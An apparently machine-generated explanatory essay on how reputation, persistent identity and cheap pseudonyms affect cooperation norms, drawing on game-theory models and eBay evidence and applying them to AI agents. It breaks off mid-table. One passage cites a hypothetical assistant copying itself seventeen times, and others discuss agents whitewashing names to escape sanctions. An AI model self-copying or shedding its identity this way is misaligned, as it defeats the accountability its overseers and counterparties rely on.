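# Persistent identity, cheap pseudonyms and reputation as preconditions for norms among AI agents

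## What do social norms need from a lasting identity?

A social norm is an informal rule of behaviour that members of a group follow because they expect one another to follow it and to penalise those who do not. Many norms hold because people meet again, remember one another and lose something when their reputation suffers. A person's reputation is the record of past conduct that others consult before dealing with them, and it is always attached to an identifier, such as a name or an account number.

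AI agents are software systems that carry out tasks for a person or an organisation with little supervision. Their operators can restart, copy or rename them at almost no cost, so it is unclear whether reputation can still support norms among agents, or between agents and people. Philosophers and game theorists studied what holds a norm in place long before these agents existed, and their results show fairly precisely the role a lasting identity plays.

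### Expectations and penalties

In *The Rules We Live By*, Cristina Bicchieri (2006) defines social norms as rules for situations in which people's interests conflict but all of them could gain by cooperating. Such a rule is a social norm if enough people know of it and prefer to follow it as long as they believe that enough others follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Those two beliefs are enough for some people, but others conform only if they also think they may be penalized for breaking the rule. The penalties are informal and range from gossip and open censure to exclusion from the group.

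Because people's preference for following a norm depends on expecting others to follow it, a norm can lose even followers who never needed the threat of a penalty. Someone who tells the truth out of habit may stop after discovering that everybody else lies. By restraining opportunists, penalties also help willing followers keep expecting others to comply.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people often follow norms even when there is almost no chance of being caught breaking them, and some norms carry no sanction at all. Where sanctions matter, they work best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, know who is who and can easily watch one another. A group that loses track of who is who can therefore keep some of its norms for a while, but it loses the means of enforcing them.

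Social norms are usually enforced by third parties, people whom the offender did not harm. An essay on AI and democracy from the Knight First Amendment Institute builds on a model by Hadfield and Weingast in which a system of norms is an equilibrium of third-party punishment, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. For example, merchants refuse to trade with a firm known for breaking its contracts, and the prospect of refusal keeps other firms honest. The essay argues that AI agents would have to predict such penalties and help impose them, because otherwise people who came to deal mostly with agents would have less reason to behave well. Merchants can refuse to trade with a firm that broke its contracts only if they can recognise the offender.

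### One partner, met again

Game theorists study the conflict between private and common interest through the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In the version used in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001), each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player loses 1. Defecting brings a player 1 more than cooperating whatever the other does (2 instead of 1, or 0 instead of −1), so two self-interested players who meet only once will both defect and get 0.

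Now suppose the same two players meet again after each round with probability *d*, and each cooperates until the other defects, then defects for good. A player who always cooperates can expect 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, or 1/(1 − *d*). A player who defects gets 2 at once and 0 from then on. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 1/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, that is, when *d* is at least 1/2. At that threshold the relationship lasts two rounds on average, so cooperation doesn't require a very long relationship, but the player deciding now must be the one who faces the later consequences.

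The end of the interaction must also stay uncertain. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen (1989) explain in *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with Ostracism* that if both players know which round is last, both defect in it because no punishment can follow. Cooperating in the round before then can't change what happens in the last, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. An agent that its operator starts for one job and then shuts down is in much the same position.

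The model's remedy is expulsion. The group produces more when more of its members cooperate, and each member can vote to exclude a defector for a round. Members also exclude anyone who fails to vote against a defector. The threat of expulsion in the final round is believable because everybody will defect in that round anyway, so the group loses nothing by having one member fewer. That threat secures cooperation in all the earlier rounds, provided that a member loses more from expulsion than they gain from cheating and does not discount the future too heavily. Expulsion works only if the group can recognize an expelled member who tries to return, which the model takes for granted.

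### When partners change

Most dealings in a large society are with people one may never meet again, so remembering who cheated is of little use to the victim. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) examines how self-interested players could still cooperate if defecting against one partner brought punishment from others. In one of its two answers, players know only their own experience, and anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting too. Bad behaviour then spreads through the community and eventually comes back to the person who began it. This threat can sustain cooperation even if players cannot identify one another, but a single mistake can set off the collapse of cooperation, and the threat weakens as the population grows.

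Kandori's other answer is to give every player a visible label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, and a fixed rule for updating it. A label might count the periods of punishment that its holder still has to serve. Because the label stays with the player, new partners can respond to past conduct as a fixed partner would. With labels, a community of changing partners can reach any outcome that benefits all its members. In *Sustaining Cooperation*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention two historical cases of community cooperation, one among medieval Maghribi traders and their overseas agents and the other among ranchers and landowners in twentieth-century California.

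In Friedman and Resnick's version, a share *a* of the players leaves for good in every period, newcomers replace them, and everyone is paired at random again. Each player sees the whole history attached to the partner's identifier, which nobody can change. The rule is to cooperate with newcomers and with veterans who kept the rule in the previous period, and to defect against a veteran who broke it. To regain good standing, an offender has to cooperate for one round while the partner defects, and so gets −1 where others get 1. A player who breaks the rule therefore gains 1 in the current period and loses 2 in the next if still there, which happens with probability 1 − *a*. Keeping the rule is at least as good as breaking it as long as *a* is no more than 1/2. The threshold is the same as with a fixed partner, even though players may never meet the same partner twice.

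All this assumes that everyone can look up everyone else. Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity*, relaxed the assumption. In their model one player, the donor, can help another at a cost *c*, and the recipient gains a larger benefit *b*. Helping improves the donor's score and refusing lowers it. Players called discriminators help only those with a good score, but each knows the scores of only a fraction *q* of the population. Cooperation can be stable only if

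*q* > *c*/*b*.

A player who refuses to help saves *c* now and loses *b* later, but only if the later partner knows about the refusal, which happens with probability *q*. If helping takes 1 from the helper's payoff and adds 2 to the other player's, two players who each decide whether to help face the prisoner's dilemma above, and the condition becomes *q* > 1/2.

The less players know about each other's records, the longer they must keep playing to sustain cooperation. Nowak and Sigmund require the average number of rounds to exceed (*bq* + *c*)/(*bq* − *c*). With a cost *c* of 1 and a benefit *b* of 2, the threshold is 3 rounds when everyone's score is known, 5 when *q* is 0.75 and 11 when *q* is 0.6. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups, because a fixed number of observers is a smaller share of the group. In simulations where about ten randomly chosen players saw each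 interaction, cooperative strategies made up 90% of the total in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

In the model, discriminators do best if they presume strangers to be good, which benefits anyone who can take a new identity at will. A discriminator who refuses to help an offender also gets a lower score, as though the refusal were an offence too.

Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020), in *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, studied that second difficulty. A record that lists only a player's own actions doesn't show whether a defection was justified. In the prisoner's dilemma, such records can support cooperation only if defecting is more tempting against a defector than against a cooperator, and either the difference is large enough or the gain from cheating is small enough. With the payoffs used here, the temptation is 1 in both cases, so everyone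 always defects in the robust kind of equilibrium they consider. Adding each partner's action to the record is enough to support cooperation. A useful reputation system therefore has to identify both parties to an interaction, because a meaningless name for one party makes the other's record unreliable.

### Deterring and predicting

Friedman and Resnick distinguish reputations that motivate good performance from those that signal a player's underlying skill, and they are interested in the first kind. Reputation motivates players by deterring misconduct, since others will hold it against the offender. It signals skill by giving others a record they can use to predict how a player will perform.

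Deterrence requires that whoever makes a decision expects to bear its consequences later and cares about them. The players in the models above have no inherent disposition to cooperate. They cooperate because their record will follow them, and they would defect in a last round they could foresee, even if their record were perfect. Good behavior under threat is therefore weak evidence of how someone will behave once the threat is gone.

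A record of past conduct can help predict future conduct even when the agent cannot be deterred. A thermometer that has read two degrees too high for a year will probably go on doing so. Prediction requires that the cause of the conduct persist and remain reliably linked to the identifier. Clark and colleagues describe earlier work in which a small share of players always defects. A past defection is then a noisy sign of the next one, so the record is useful even though those players cannot be deterred.

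In human life the two jobs are rarely separate, because the same person remembers the offence, has the character that led to it and suffers the penalty. A restaurant that keeps its name but changes its cook is a mild exception. The owner still has good reason to protect the name, but last year's reviews are now a poor guide to the food.

### What an AI agent consists of

Here, an AI agent is a system that takes general instructions, makes a plan and acts on it in the world, for instance by placing orders or signing up suppliers. It has several parts that an operator can change separately. The model is the trained system, in practice a very large set of numbers called weights. A single model can run as thousands of instances at once, each with its own task. The instructions are the text describing what an instance should do and how. Memory includes the working text of the current task, called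 the context, and any notes the agent keeps in outside storage. Tools are the programs and services it can use. The account is the identifier others see, and the principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for.

| Part | Restarting | Copying | Renaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Stays the same | The same model runs both copies | Stays the same |
| Instructions | Stay, unless the operator rewrites them | Both copies start with them and may diverge later | Stay the same |
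| Memory | The context disappears; stored notes survive if the operator keeps them | Identical up to the split, then separate unless both use one store | Stays the same |
| Tools | Stay the same | Available to both if both have the credentials | Mostly stay; some may need a new login |
| Account | Stays the same | Both share one, or the copy gets its own | New, with an empty record |
| Principal | Stays the same | Stays the same | Stays the same |

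Restarting an agent weakens deterrence more than prediction. The new instance runs on the same model, so the old record may still be a good guide to how it will behave. But the instance that did the damage is gone and cannot be penalized, and without stored notes its successor has no information about what happened.

When AI agents can copy themselves, it becomes unclear how many parties there are. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a household assistant that makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up the internet connection, and ask whether the result is one agent or eighteen. The answer depends on the purpose of the count. The post *Different senses in which two AIs can be the same* distinguishes, among other things, between having the same weights, the same context and the same memory. Two instances with the same weights may share dispositions without knowing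 each other's plans, whereas instances that write to a shared store of notes can pursue a plan together. Weights alone also don't determine an agent's goals, which Arbel and colleagues trace to a mixture of training, instructions and accumulated memories that no human fully controls or observes.

All three operations leave the model and the principal unchanged, but an outsider often sees only the account. Arbel and colleagues argue that this makes sanctions hard to target, since a sanction that falls on a different AI does not deter the one that did wrong. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) adds that some agents persist while others come and go within seconds. There may therefore be no agent left to sanction.

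Changing names is the easiest way to escape punishment, and it requires no AI. Under Friedman and Resnick's rule, everyone cooperates with newcomers and punishes veterans who misbehave. If one player can change names for free, that player can defect, collect 2, drop the name and return as a newcomer with whom everybody cooperates. The defector then gets 2 in each round while the honest players get 1, because the punishment applies only to the abandoned name.

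## How much cooperation survives when a new name costs nothing?

A cheap pseudonym is an identifier that its holder can replace at little or no cost. Dropping a name with a bad record and returning as an apparent newcomer is called whitewashing. Under a rule that punishes only the offender, whitewashers earn more than honest players, so honest players have an incentive to whitewash too, and once everyone does, everyone gets a payoff of 0. Such a rule therefore can't sustain cooperation when names are free. Friedman and Resnick worked out how much cooperation other rules could sustain.

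The model still pairs players at random and keeps a public record, and newcomers still replace a share *a* of the players after each round. The only change is that any player may take a new identifier for free before a round, and nobody can tell that player from a genuine newcomer. Welfare is the average payoff per player per round, which is 1 if everyone always cooperates and 0 if everyone always defects. Each defection lowers the pair's total payoff by 1, so welfare equals 1 minus the share of moves that are defections.

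### Punishing everyone

If the group can't find the offender, it can punish all its members. Suppose everyone cooperates until any member defects, and then everyone defects for good. A new name doesn't protect the defector, because the punishment doesn't depend on names. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *a* is at most 1/2, the same limit as with permanent names, and welfare is again 1.

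A single wrong move ends cooperation for the whole population. Friedman and Resnick assume that each player makes the wrong move by accident with a small probability ε, such as through a dropped connection or a mistyped key. However small ε is, someone eventually slips, and long-run average welfare is 0. A few malicious players who enjoy the damage have the same effect, and a system that one person can bring down is likely to attract them.

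A more forgiving rule limits the punishment to a fixed number of rounds, after which everyone cooperates again. This works in a small group where errors are very rare. But if each member errs on average once in 1,000 moves, the chance of at least one error in a given round is about 63% in a group of 1,000 and above 99.9% in a group of 10,000. Groups this large would hardly ever finish one punishment before another error triggered the next.

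### Paying dues

Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make a new name worth less than an old one with a good record. Newcomers "pay dues" by accepting worse treatment until they have built up a good record, which takes one round in the model. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two veterans in good standing. When a newcomer meets a veteran, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability *q*. A defection gives the veteran 2 and the newcomer −1. A public random draw before each round decides whether veterans defect against newcomers, so everyone can tell permitted defection from cheating. If a player breaks these rules, others always defect against the old name, so the player does better to start again as a newcomer under a new one.

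People have developed similar customs without working from a theorem. Friedman and Resnick cite Kollock's report on online trading of cards for the game *Magic*, in which the trader without a reputation had to send a card first and risk getting nothing back.

The dues must be high enough to deter a veteran from cheating. Cheating gains 1 at once, whatever the partner does. With probability 1 − *a* the cheat is still there in the next round, now as a newcomer. A share 1 − *a* of the possible partners are veterans, and against a veteran who collects dues the cheat gets −1 instead of 1, a loss of 2. The other partners are newcomers, from whom the cheat could have collected dues as a veteran, so the loss is 1. The expected loss in that round is

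*q*[2(1 − *a*) + *a*] = *q*(2 − *a*).

After one round as a newcomer the player is a veteran again and the loss stops. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if (1 − *a*) × *q*(2 − *a*) is at least 1, that is, if

*q* ≥ 1/((1 − *a*)(2 − *a*)).

The same sum also deters newcomers from defecting. A newcomer who defects to avoid paying saves 1 but has to start again in the next round.

Since dues cost the group something, the best *q* is the smallest one that deters. A randomly chosen player is a veteran facing a newcomer with probability *a*(1 − *a*), and defects in that case with probability *q*. With the smallest sufficient *q*, the share of moves that are defections is *a*/(2 − *a*), and average welfare is

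1 − *a*/(2 − *a*).

If a tenth of the players leave in each round, veterans have to collect dues with a probability of about 0.58, and welfare is about 0.95. If three tenths leave, the probability rises to about 0.84 and welfare falls to about 0.82. These figures and the others in the table come from the formulas for a very large population with no errors.

| Share leaving per round (*a*) | Average stay in rounds | Dues probability needed (*q*) | Average welfare | Cost per player over a lifetime |
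|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 50 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| 0.38 | 2.6 | just under 1 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 (impossible) | – | – |

Each player loses a little more than half the value of one round of mutual cooperation, once in its lifetime, and this loss barely changes down the table. Welfare falls mainly because shorter-lived players have fewer rounds over which to spread the loss. Free renaming does little harm to players who stay for dozens of rounds.

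Under this rule, no veteran cheats on purpose, and only players who slipped by accident change names to escape punishment. Yet nearly all the dues fall on genuine newcomers who have done nothing wrong, because other people could whitewash.

### Players who don't stay long

The dues probability needed rises with *a* and reaches 1 at *a* = (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38, where (1 − *a*)(2 − *a*) = 1. Veterans then defect against every newcomer they meet, so one round of dues can't deter anybody above that point. With permanent names the limit was 1/2, so players who stay for between 2 and about 2.6 rounds on average would cooperate under names they can't change, but not under this rule. Spreading the dues over two rounds doesn't obviously help, because a newcomer in the first round would then have to wait longer for the reward. Friedman and Resnick prove their own results only for *a* below 0.3.

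For AI agents, the relevant length of stay is that of whoever chooses the conduct and bears its consequences. An instance that its operator starts for one transaction and then deletes has an *a* of 1, and no dues could deter it. If the operator decides how the instances behave and sends hundreds of them into the same market over the years, the operator's *a* is close to 0 and modest dues are enough. The model predicts no cooperation in the first case and almost full cooperation in the second, but it can't determine which case fits a given agent.

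### Why no other rule does much better

Friedman and Resnick prove that, under certain conditions, no rule can improve on paying dues, wasteful as it looks. For any welfare level above 1 − *a*/(2 − *a*), no equilibrium reaches that level if *a* is below 0.3, errors are rare enough, and the population is larger than some constant divided by the error rate ε. The theorem covers every strategy available to the players, including those that use the complete public history.

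The proof combines two ideas, one about what deterrence requires and one about the most efficient way to provide it. First, veterans must on average do better than newcomers by enough to make cheating and starting again unattractive. In a small group without errors, this gap can be temporary, with newcomers mistreated only after a round in which a veteran misbehaved. But among 10,000 players who each err once in a hundred moves, about 100 defections happen by accident in every round, give or take 10, so one additional, deliberate defection hardly changes the total. The treatment of newcomers in the next round can't respond to it, so the gap has to be there all the time.

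The least wasteful way to create the gap between veterans' and newcomers' payoffs is to let veterans defect against newcomers. Each such defection takes 2 units of welfare from the newcomer and gives 1 to the veteran, so it widens the gap by 3 units while destroying only 1. If two newcomers defect against each other instead, each loses 1 unit, so the group loses 2, and veterans gain nothing. For this reason, Friedman and Resnick conclude that starting newcomers with small stakes and letting them work their way up is less efficient than dues that go to veterans.

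The theorem assumes that renaming is free. Friedman and Resnick show that charging entry fees or limiting each person to one identifier would let the group trust newcomers, though fees would keep some people out.

### Strategies that spread by success

Friedman and Resnick ask what far-sighted players would do. In *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, Feldman and Chuang study which strategies would survive if those with above-average scores spread and the others died out. In their model, whitewashers always defect and change names after every encounter.

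Whitewashers get the highest payoff in the game in every round against tit-for-tat, the strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move, because tit-for-tat players cooperate with strangers. Even if tit-for-tat players cooperate with a stranger only with probability *p*, whitewashers spread at any *p* above 0. With the payoffs used here, a whitewasher among them averages 2*p* a round, while they average *p* with each other. Cautious tit-for-tat players can start to spread among whitewashers only if more than half of their encounters are with one another. Feldman and Chuang find that a high enough price for a new name would make tit-for-tat stable again.

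Feldman and Chuang then add whitewashers to Nowak and Sigmund's helping game, in which discriminators help only partners with a good score. Discriminators can win only if they help strangers with a probability *p* below 1/2. This limit applies when half of the players start with a good score. If all of them do, discriminators can win with a higher *p*, and if none do, whitewashers always win. A *p* below 1/2 is also not always low enough. For a helping cost *c* of 1 and a benefit *b* of 2, with every discriminator's score known and whitewashers still rare, Feldman and Chuang's formula requires *p* to be below 1/4.

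Once the whitewashers are gone, average welfare is *p*(*b* − *c*)/2 per round. A population that helps strangers one time in four therefore loses three quarters of the welfare it could have had, far more than the 5% loss in Friedman and Resnick's model with *a* = 0.1. The main reason seems to be that a discriminator who refuses a stranger in the helping game spoils its own score. Veterans in Friedman and Resnick's model keep their good standing when they collect dues, because everyone can see that the partner was a newcomer.

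Longer games also favour whitewashers, whereas in Nowak and Sigmund's original model longer games favour discriminators. An ordinary defector's reputation gets worse over time, and others stop helping it. A whitewasher avoids this by taking new names, so others treat it as a stranger however long the game lasts.

### What the record has to contain

Paying dues depends on a fairly detailed record. A veteran follows the rule by defecting against a cooperating newcomer but breaks it by defecting against a cooperating veteran, so others can tell whether a defection broke the rule only if the record includes the partner's status at the time. Friedman and Resnick assume that everyone can look up everything, including the histories of a partner's past partners.

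With permanent names, the rule that Clark and colleagues use for records of both players' moves needs less information than the dues rule. Two players in good standing cooperate, and both defect if either is in bad standing. A partner's move then reveals the partner's standing, so the record doesn't need to include it. Under the dues rule, a newcomer who pays dues cooperates exactly as a veteran would, so a log of who cooperated with whom would also have to show who was new.

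Many real systems record only a trader's own behavior. Clark and colleagues put eBay and Amazon Marketplace in this group, while Airbnb lets users look up the feedback a partner has given to others. When records show only a player's own moves, cooperation can require some players, determined by their records, to cooperate even with defectors. Otherwise, too many players would end up with records so bad that they always defect.

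Cooperation suffers more when players can edit their records than when they can abandon them. Pei (2024), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, studies players who can delete single entries, as a seller might by bribing or threatening a dissatisfied customer. A player who takes a new name loses the good entries along with the bad and has to earn trust again. Deleting a single entry leaves the rest intact, so a new entry can never make the player worse off. Players then cooperate only to improve their records, and they have no reason to do so once a record is nearly as good as it can usefully be.

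When players live long enough, most of the population are old players with excellent records who defect, and Pei proves that cooperation then almost disappears in every equilibrium. In Friedman and Resnick's model, by contrast, longer lives help cooperation. At intermediate lifespans, Pei finds that some cooperation can survive if defecting is more tempting against a cooperator than against a defector. If it is more tempting against a defector, none survives, at least in equilibria that withstand small private differences in payoffs. Clark and colleagues had found that cooperation did better in this second case when nobody could edit records.

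### No names at all

Whitewashing would be pointless if players ignored names. Kandori's contagion strategy doesn't use names, because anyone who suffers a defection starts defecting against everyone. If one of a million players starts defecting, and every cooperator who meets a defector defects from then on, about 65% of the population is defecting after 20 rounds.

The prospect of contagion deters a defector only if the other players are willing to carry out the threat. Pei's *Lecture 16* (2023) explains why they may not be. A player who has just met the first defector believes that hardly anyone else has started defecting. Cooperating with the next partner would slow the contagion, which benefits the player, so the player may forgive. Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that a player who cooperates with a defector loses a lot. The loss has to rise with the size of the group,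 and in large groups it becomes implausibly high.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this problem with milder punishment. After each round, all players see the same random number, and if it is high enough, they disregard past defections and cooperate again. The chance of this amnesty can be set so that a player is exactly indifferent between cooperating and starting a contagion of defection. A player who has already met a defector knows that the contagion is under way, and that one more defector makes less difference when there are others. This player therefore prefers to defect, which makes the threat of punishment credible.

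Ellison also showed how to do without the random number. The players treat their rounds as several separate games, for example one in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, and another in rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on. A defection in one game has no effect on the others, and the long gaps between a game's rounds make the punishment milder. If the players are patient enough, cooperation is possible for any prisoner's dilemma payoffs and any group size, and Ellison's equilibrium survives small amounts of random error.

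Contagion works less well in markets than in the prisoner's dilemma. In Pei's example, a buyer chooses whether to trust a seller, who chooses whether to make an effort. A buyer cheated by one seller still expects the next to be honest, so would lose money by refusing to deal. Pei describes a later construction by Deb and González-Díaz that solves this by delaying the punishment until the buyer has reason to think many sellers have started cheating. It requires a large community and very patient players who all follow an elaborate timetable.

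*Cooperation and Community Responsibility* (Deb, 2008) lets players announce a name before each game, though nobody can verify it. This is enough for a folk theorem, meaning that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than the minimum the others could force on them. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching* (Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) proves a folk theorem for a very broad class of games, even without records, communication or shared random numbers. In theory, then, patient players can sustain cooperation without names.

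### A few players who always defect

These results assume that everybody is rational and knows that everybody else is. Ellison had already warned that a single player who always defected would defeat the contagion strategies. If past defections were random errors, players can expect nearly everyone to cooperate after an amnesty, but a player who has met several committed defectors may expect to meet more and see no point in cooperating again.

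Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no strategy can sustain much cooperation in a large anonymous group if some players always defect and nobody knows exactly how many. If a rational player defects in every round, the others see just what they would have seen with one more committed defector. When *n* and *n* + 1 defectors are about equally likely, the group can't react strongly to that difference, so the rational player loses little by defecting. A defector also does better than a cooperator in any round, so rational players almost always defect. The argument resembles Friedman and Resnick's, in which one deliberate defection goes unnoticed among a hundred accidental ones, but a group without names can't identify newcomers to collect dues from them.

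Sugaya and Wolitzky's earlier working paper *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020) can be used to quantify this. With the payoffs used here, the average payoff of rational players can't exceed 2Δ, where Δ measures how much one extra defector changes the probability distribution of the number of defectors. If each of a million players independently has a one in 10,000 chance of being a committed defector, the expected number of defectors is 100, Δ is about 0.04, and rational players get at most about 0.08 on average, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If the expected number is only one, the limit is about 0.74, which leaves room for a good deal of cooperation.

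Cooperation suffers because players are uncertain how many defectors there are, and this uncertainty normally grows with the size of the group. Anonymous players are therefore better off in smaller groups. If each player is a defector with probability ε, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that the best group size is on the order of 1/ε, even though a smaller group offers fewer opportunities to trade.

### The order of limits

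Economists have proved both that anonymous cooperation is possible and that it isn't, and much of the disagreement comes from the order in which they take limits. Friedman and Resnick point this out for the anonymous prisoner's dilemma with random errors. If the population stays fixed while the error rate falls to zero, and grows only afterwards, Ellison's strategies achieve welfare of 1. If the error rate stays fixed while the population grows, and errors become rare only afterwards, the best achievable welfare is 0, as Friedman showed in 1999.

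Which case applies depends on the expected number of errors per round, which is the population times the error rate. This number goes to zero in Ellison's case and grows without limit in Friedman's. A big market of software agents looks much more like Friedman's case, since even 10,000 agents that go wrong only once in 1,000 transactions would produce about ten errors per round. Friedman and Resnick used the same order of limits as Friedman for their theorem on dues, because they expected at least one error per round in the online communities they had in mind.

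Deb and colleagues take a group of a given size and allow its members to be as patient as necessary. Some older theorems instead hold patience fixed and show that cooperation vanishes as the group grows, which leaves open whether more patient players could sustain it. The theorem on committed defectors holds however patient the players are, so it is the more serious objection to cooperation without names.

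Names that players can't change make cooperation possible again, though they don't guarantee it. Players can treat each partner separately and ignore what happens elsewhere, but any two players in a large group rarely meet, so this works only if the expected number of future rounds is large compared with the number of players, *N*. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that without communication, the expected number of rounds must be at least on the order of √*N*, because information about defectors spreads slowly when players learn only from their own encounters. If partners can talk before they play and share blacklists of known defectors, a number of rounds that is large compared with log *N* is enough. For a million players, *N*, √*N* and log *N* are 1,000,000, 1,000 and about 14, though these are orders of magnitude rather than exact thresholds.

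Even lasting names don't always make cooperation possible. In *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022), large groups in which some members never contribute to a public good can't sustain voluntary contributions, even if everyone is identifiable and the group can pay those who contribute. A forthcoming article by Sugaya and Wolitzky gives a more general condition for games in which random noise obscures each player's actions. In these games, cooperation is impossible if the amount of information per member that the group's observations can carry is much smaller than the rate at which members discount the future.

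Blacklists are the easiest of these remedies to implement, but they are also the most directly disabled by free renaming, because a whitewasher's new name isn't on the list. A group that can't stop its members from changing names has to treat every unknown name with suspicion.

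## What happens in practice where names can be dropped?

In its early years, eBay came fairly close to meeting the conditions of the dues model. A seller could take a new name by registering again, but the new account started with a feedback score of zero and carried a sunglasses icon for its first 30 days. If the model is right, buyers should have paid unknown sellers less than established ones.

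### What an established name earned on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, tested this with a postcard dealer who had a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. Earlier studies had compared different sellers, so they couldn't fully separate the value of a good score from the value of better goods, descriptions or service. Here the same dealer sold everything. He put together 200 pairs of similar lots of vintage postcards, and a random device determined which lot in each pair he would sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. A listing error spoiled two of the pairs.

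Over twelve weeks, the dealer sold 63% of the lots under his established name and 56% under the new ones. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay the established name 8.1% more, or $1.23 on a lot at the median price of $14.99. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may reflect buyers' personal experience with the dealer. Counted lot by lot, 24% of the bidders on the established name's lots had left him feedback before the experiment, compared with 11% of the bidders on the other lots.

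The 8% discount works like dues, because honest newcomers pay it along with whitewashers. Whether it deters cheating depends on how much the seller still plans to sell. A seller who takes the money for a $15 lot and keeps the cards gains at most $15. Switching to a new name costs $1.23 a sale, which cancels that gain after about a dozen sales if the discount lasts that long. It probably does, since the new names collected up to 17 positive ratings during the experiment without measurably closing the gap. The dealer typically listed dozens of items a week and would have lost the $15 within a few weeks, but someone with only one box of cards to sell would not.

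This calculation assumes that sellers who cheat lose their good name, but on eBay a complaint or two may have done them no harm. In a second experiment, the researchers bought lots from three of the new names and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying that the goods were not as described. The dealer then offered 35 more pairs of lots, one under a name with complaints and the other under a new name without any. He sold 14 of the lots under names with complaints and 16 of the others, and what buyers would pay did not measurably differ. Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers looked only at the net score on the listing, which a complaint or two hardly changed. The sample was small, though, and buyers may have distrusted complaints from accounts that had no feedback of their own.

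The buyers who ignored complaints missed useful information, because a new eBay seller's record could predict trouble even though it did little to deter it. Among sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings on one day in 1999, those with a clean record got a neutral or negative rating in 0.7% of sales, compared with 2.5% for those with one earlier blemish.

Resnick and colleagues admit that the system worked better than it should have. They suggest that the time and skill needed to become a seller may have kept dishonest people out, or that skilled cheats could earn more elsewhere. The first reason would apply less to AI agents, which can open an account and write a listing in minutes.

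### Bad records and new names

Complaints had a much larger effect in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2010), which tracked eBay sellers over time. After a seller's first negative rating, weekly sales went from growing by 5% to shrinking by 8%. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and did much less damage. Part of the difference from the postcard experiment may come from a change in what eBay showed buyers. In 2003, after that experiment, eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the net score. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier version of Cabral and Hortacsu's work, in which the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after this change.

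Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more negative ratings than their lifetime average. This could happen because a seller who had decided to abandon a name no longer needed to protect its reputation, or because the business was failing for other reasons and the complaints led the seller to leave. Cabral and Hortacsu's earlier working paper presents a model in which effort falls after the first negative rating, and sellers with bad records are more likely to exit and "possibly re-enter under a new identity". But a rise in complaints before an exit doesn't show whether the seller came back under another name.

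Researchers can observe name changes directly among plumbing firms. In *Names and Reputations*, McDevitt (2011) found that a residential plumbing firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the mean was 133.2% more likely to change its name. Firms with longer track records were less likely to change names or to close. Firms that had invested more in the business, for instance through advertising, were more likely to change names than to close.

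This is the clearest evidence of whitewashing among the human cases, and it comes from a trade where changing names costs money, since a firm has to repaint its vans and tell customers how to find it. Firms also seem to keep names with a long history, which fits the theory. But we can't tell from a correlation why each owner changed the name. Some troubled firms may have been renamed because they had a new owner.

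A name can become a liability even when its holder has done nothing wrong. When the United States entered the First World War in 1917, German-sounding names became suspect, including those of many American banks. *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand* finds that the few German-named banks that kept their names lost assets, deposits and market share compared with other banks. Banks that took new names fared better. The backlash had nothing to do with how the banks had been run, so a system that made names permanent would have left them no way to escape a penalty they hadn't earned.

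A business that holds many names at once may not need to drop any of them. In a joint complaint, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, and the state of Illinois accuse a Chicago-area company of posing as thousands of local home repair businesses. According to the complaint, each had an online profile with a nearby address and a local phone number, and often five-star reviews. If that is true, a dissatisfied customer who turned to an apparent competitor could have hired the same company again. Running many identifiers that pass for independent parties is called a Sybil attack, and customers may find it hard to spot. The postcard dealer sold under eight names for twelve weeks, and none of the messages he received suggested that any bidder had noticed.

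### Hiding a name in the laboratory

Market data rarely show what would have happened if names had been permanent. Kamei (2015), in *Endogenous Reputation Formation*, made that comparison in a laboratory at the University of Michigan, where 236 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Each player got 25 points if both cooperated and 10 if both defected. A lone defector got 30 and the partner 5. The computer randomly paired the members of each group in every round. After each round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing, so it lasted 20 rounds on average. Everyone played five games, each with different people.

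Every player had an identification number. In some versions of the game, partners always saw it. In others, players could choose before each round to hide it, for free or for 2 points. The versions also differed in whether only the partner or the whole group learned what an identified player had done. The table shows the share of moves in which players cooperated and, in brackets, the share in which they hid their number.

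| Who learns about an identified player's move | Number always shown | Hiding is free | Hiding costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
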